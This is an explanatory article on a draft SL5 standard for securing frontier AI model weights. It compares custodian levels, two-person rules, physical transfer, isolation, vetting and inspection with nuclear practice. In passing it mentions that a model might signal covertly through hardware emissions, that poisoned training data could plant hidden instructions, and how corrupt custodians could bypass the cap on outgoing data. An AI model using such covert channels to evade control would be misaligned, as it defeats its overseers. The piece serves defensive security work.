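Electronic equipment gives off faint signals from which a spy can sometimes reconstruct data, so the whole zone needs shielding. The racks that hold protected models need a second layer, rated at 100 decibels, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. The authors also think an advanced model might be able to send messages by varying its hardware's emissions.

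The draft allows engineers to work from remote offices, for example in San Francisco, as long as those offices are also Red Zones. All traffic between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic.

### Custodians and escorts

The draft sorts staff into five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights, with more obligations at each level. Staff at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at SenL-4 must also give notice of travel, and custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

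The draft standard includes both forms of the two-person rule. It requires two-person integrity in Red Zones at all times and dual authorization for operations on the weights. At least one of the two people authorizing an operation must be a SenL-5 custodian.

A second custodian in a server room could see a colleague unplug a drive, open a rack or attach a device to a cable, but would learn very little from watching the colleague type, since a command that copies a model looks much like one that backs up a log. Unlike the Air Force's rules, the SL5 draft doesn't require each partner to know the task well enough to detect a wrong act, so its two-person integrity mainly protects the hardware, and dual authorization has to protect the data.

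The escort rule may be the least practical part. Every desk on the network is in a Red Zone, where SenL-5 custodians must continuously escort everyone else, including people at SenL-4. If 300 researchers worked there and each custodian could watch six, the company would need 50 custodians on escort duty at any given time. It could instead promote all 300 researchers to SenL-5, but then the top level would no longer be a small, closely watched group. Both numbers exceed the "low tens" of people to whom some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights.

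A later version could fix this by adding a separate clearance for people who work on the network but never enter an enclave. The rule makes much more sense for a server room that people visit a few times a week.

### Moving a model between two sites

Suppose a company has trained a one-terabyte model at a site in Texas and wants to run it at a second site in Virginia. The two enclaves can't have a direct link, and the file is far too large for the cap on data leaving the first one. The draft therefore requires encrypted physical media with "appropriate physical safeguards", but leaves the procedure to the company. One that combined the draft's other rules with nuclear practice might look like this:

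1. An engineer requests a copy, and two people approve it, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian.
2. Signed software in the Texas enclave encrypts the weights and writes them to a numbered drive.
3. Two custodians lock the drive in a case, fit a numbered seal, record both numbers and carry the case out through the mantrap.
4. They stay with it until they hand it to another authorised pair. The key doesn't travel with them.
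5. Two custodians in Virginia check the seal and both numbers before they take the drive into their enclave.
6. The accelerators there prove their identity by attestation and receive the key. Software confirms that the checksum matches the original.
7. Two custodians destroy the drive.

A weapons crew would find the third, fourth and fifth steps familiar. They include a seal, a record, an unbroken chain of two-person teams and an inspection on arrival. The inspection matters, since the Air Force discovered its six misplaced warheads in 2007 through a check by the receiving crew.

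The number of objects to guard changes in a way that it wouldn't for a warhead:

| Stage | Warheads in Texas | Warheads on the road | Warheads in Virginia | Model copies in Texas | Model copies on the road | Model copies in Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| During the journey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Afterwards | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Unlike the warhead, which leaves one store when it moves to another, the model remains in Texas after the company sends it to Virginia, so a thief could now steal it from either site. To get back to one site, the company would have to delete the Texas copy, every backup, and every part of the model held in accelerator memory. Two people could watch the deletion, but neither could be sure that nobody had copied the model earlier.

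The most dangerous moment is different too. Whoever hijacks a convoy carrying a warhead has the weapon, even if a coded lock prevents its use. A hijacker who takes the drive gets only encrypted data, and the company can send another. The escort is still useful, because the thief could keep the drive in case the key leaks. But the company should worry more about the second step, when software in the enclave writes a complete model to something a person can carry.

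That step also bypasses the cap on outgoing data. A model that would take years to leave the enclave under a strict cap can leave on a drive in an afternoon. Two corrupt custodians could avoid the cap by writing an extra drive, using a key they controlled. To guard against this, people who don't write the drives could account for the blank ones, as the Air Force does with unused seals.

A company that moved a finished model once a month could follow this procedure carefully. Training across several sites would require far more trips. The authors speculate that sites might train separately and exchange their updates on physical media once a day. If four sites each sent a drive to each of the other three every day, custodians would move 12 drives a day, or 4,380 a year. At that rate, the checks would probably become as routine as the flashlight inspections at Minot. Each site would also train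 for a day at a time without the others' updates, which may make the training too inefficient to be worth doing. A company that wants to train its largest models under these rules may have to put all the accelerators in one place.

### A network without customers

A network with no outside connections can't serve the public. In May 2025, Thiergart listed whether companies could still run any inference at SL5 as an open research question. The draft allows it, but only for a company's own staff and AI systems.

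The company decides which of its models are dangerous enough to need SL5 protection, and it can still serve the rest to customers from ordinary data centres. Once it sells a protected model, though, it has to put a copy on machines that customers can reach, and a thief will target that copy. The enclave would still help protect the internal copy from sabotage, but it would no longer keep the weights secret.

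In practice, the draft protects a company's head start. A company might keep a new model internal for nine months, use it for research, and release it after building a better one. During those months, rivals could not steal the weights from a public service. The draft would protect the public less, because a criminal could misuse a dangerous model just as easily after nine months unless defences had improved by then.

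The best argument for isolation is that an internet-connected system is so hard to defend. RAND warned in 2024 that off-the-shelf defences are unlikely to keep out a determined and capable state. A year later Nevo wrote that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a top-priority state operation. He proposed that the US government build and own secure data centres and run them with companies, much as it runs its national laboratories. The full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. He would begin with small pilots that run models but don't train them from scratch.

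RAND judged the products available at the time, so better chips could weaken the case for isolation. If accelerators could reliably keep weights secret from a compromised host, a company might be able to serve the public without giving up so much security, though the current draft doesn't rely on this.

Thiergart and colleagues address the loss of customers differently. They expect a frontier model's economic value to come increasingly from automating the company's own research and speeding up science, more than from sales. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI may be one or two years from autonomously building its successor. A company that gets most of a model's value this way might be willing to stop selling its best model to the public.

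This is a reasonable forecast, but AI companies have an interest in making such predictions, and the argument leaves out that customers help pay for the research. A company that kept its best model to itself would lose those sales, while a rival that sold an equally good model would have the income and could still use the model for research. The argument is therefore more convincing if every leading company has to follow the same rules, or if a government pays.

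According to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5 unless something changes. In that case, the models the draft is most meant to protect would spend their first months or years outside the enclaves it describes.

### What the authors haven't settled

The biggest uncertainty concerns people. The US government's security clearances begin with a long questionnaire called the SF-86. The draft proposes a "Private SF-86" for all staff, based on information a company can lawfully obtain. Custodians and people at SenL-4 would also be interviewed, along with their references. The company would screen custodians again every 13 months and monitor them closely in between. RAND recommended repeating the screening more than twice as often, even for SL3.

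The authors call this the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, and they doubt that it is enough. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Nevo points out that the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants, are a precedent for exceptions to employment law. A similar exception might let AI companies ask questions that the law now forbids.

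A government that shared secret intelligence for vetting might well insist on clearances and citizenship, requirements that the SL5 Task Force wanted to avoid and that Thiergart doesn't think AI companies have time for. The task force's *Open Questions* include how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow the planned monitoring.

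Private vetting alone is probably not enough against an attacker with decades of preparation. Government vetting isn't either, as the cases of Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen show. The authors seem to accept this, because they give the weakness of private vetting as a reason for dual authorization. A state would then have to recruit or deceive two people, though it could still place both in the company years in advance.

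The authors also don't know whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection between sites against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. They mention the consequences for training, but staff would be affected too. Without secure links, an engineer in San Francisco couldn't work on a network whose data centre was in Texas.

Incoming data is even harder to handle. A warhead in storage takes in almost nothing from outside, while a model in development constantly needs new text, code and images. An attacker can plant material in that data to corrupt a model during training, or to give it hidden instructions later. Under the draft, companies would hold all outside data in a separate area until automated screening cleared it, and people would review anything it flagged. The draft acknowledges that the best current screening isn't good enough against a sophisticated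 attacker. It requires companies to invest in better methods that may or may not work.

### Who would inspect the company

Under the draft, a company would inspect its own Red Zones, and its chief security officer or a site's security manager would certify that they met the standard. The draft also lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

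*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a 2025 RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues, compared US security rules for industries including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and defence contracting. It found that companies are less likely to comply fully without independent checks. The US health department at first relied mainly on organisations to assess their own protection of patient records. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread failures, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards. The Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some hadn't set up multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win a contract.

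An outside check can also be too weak. Payment-card companies require merchants to scan their systems for known flaws, but some approved scanning tools missed flaws they should have found, and insecure merchants received certificates. The health department at one point had only 60 investigators for more than a million organisations. The law behind the chemical industry's security programme expired in 2023, so the agency in charge can no longer enforce its rules.

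Nuclear power plants are a closer comparison for this purpose than nuclear weapons, because many belong to companies with commercial reasons to save money on security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses plant operators, requires them to report events that could compromise security, and concentrates its inspections on operators with repeated or serious problems. An AI inspectorate could be more thorough than the health department's, since it would have to inspect only a few companies and perhaps a few dozen sites.

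Inspectors of model weights couldn't confirm by counting that nothing was missing, as weapons inspectors can. They could examine the walls, test the shielding, measure the cap on outgoing data and read the approval records, but the most informative test would be an attempted theft. Nevo proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every three months, using secret software flaws, break-ins and insiders' credentials.

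Such inspectors would learn exactly where a company's security was weak, which would make them attractive targets for spies. The nuclear rules keep people who know how to bypass a weapon's safeguards off the teams that have access to a weapon. A company could apply the same idea by denying inspectors access to the real weights and letting them try to steal a dummy model, a file of random numbers as large as the real one.

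Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to organise oversight and rated the security each would probably achieve:

| Approach | Who checks | What happens to a company that fails | Expected security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards required by law | Government inspectors and testers | Fines or suspension of operations | High |
| Approval for federal use | Outside assessors | Loss of approval to supply the government | Medium |
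| Industry certification | Outside auditors and an industry committee | Loss of the certificate | Medium-low |
| Voluntary cooperation | No required check | Nothing | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements. They had too little public data on the security of the organisations they studied to say which system worked best, and they interviewed few current employees of AI companies. But the lower rows of the table are of little use to a company that expects an attack by 1,000 state-backed experts. Only the legal approach combines compulsory standards with inspectors who could imitate such attackers. It is also the most expensive for companies, and the researchers warn that strict rules could slow them down or keep smaller firms out.

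The United States is much closer to the bottom row. On 3 December 2026, leaders of the Trump administration's AI task force and executives of AI companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of an existing accord. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The six companies involved (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. By the end of January 2027, they are to write standards for their internal controls and set up independent committees to review whether they are keeping to the accord.

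The government is also developing a way to examine new models before release. It hasn't published the framework, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) says submitted models would reportedly stay in high-security environments during a 30-day review, with detailed access logs and limits on use by the company's staff. If a submission includes the weights and the government holds them, the government's site will need inspecting too.

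Outside auditors are an improvement on self-certification, even if the companies choose them. But the companies have to hire them a month before finishing the standards for internal controls, and it isn't clear what those controls must cover. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that the accord's "critical areas" are still not fully defined. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, describes the auditors' job as monitoring model safety, which may not include protecting weights from theft. If it doesn't, an auditor could approve a company without checking who can copy its weights.
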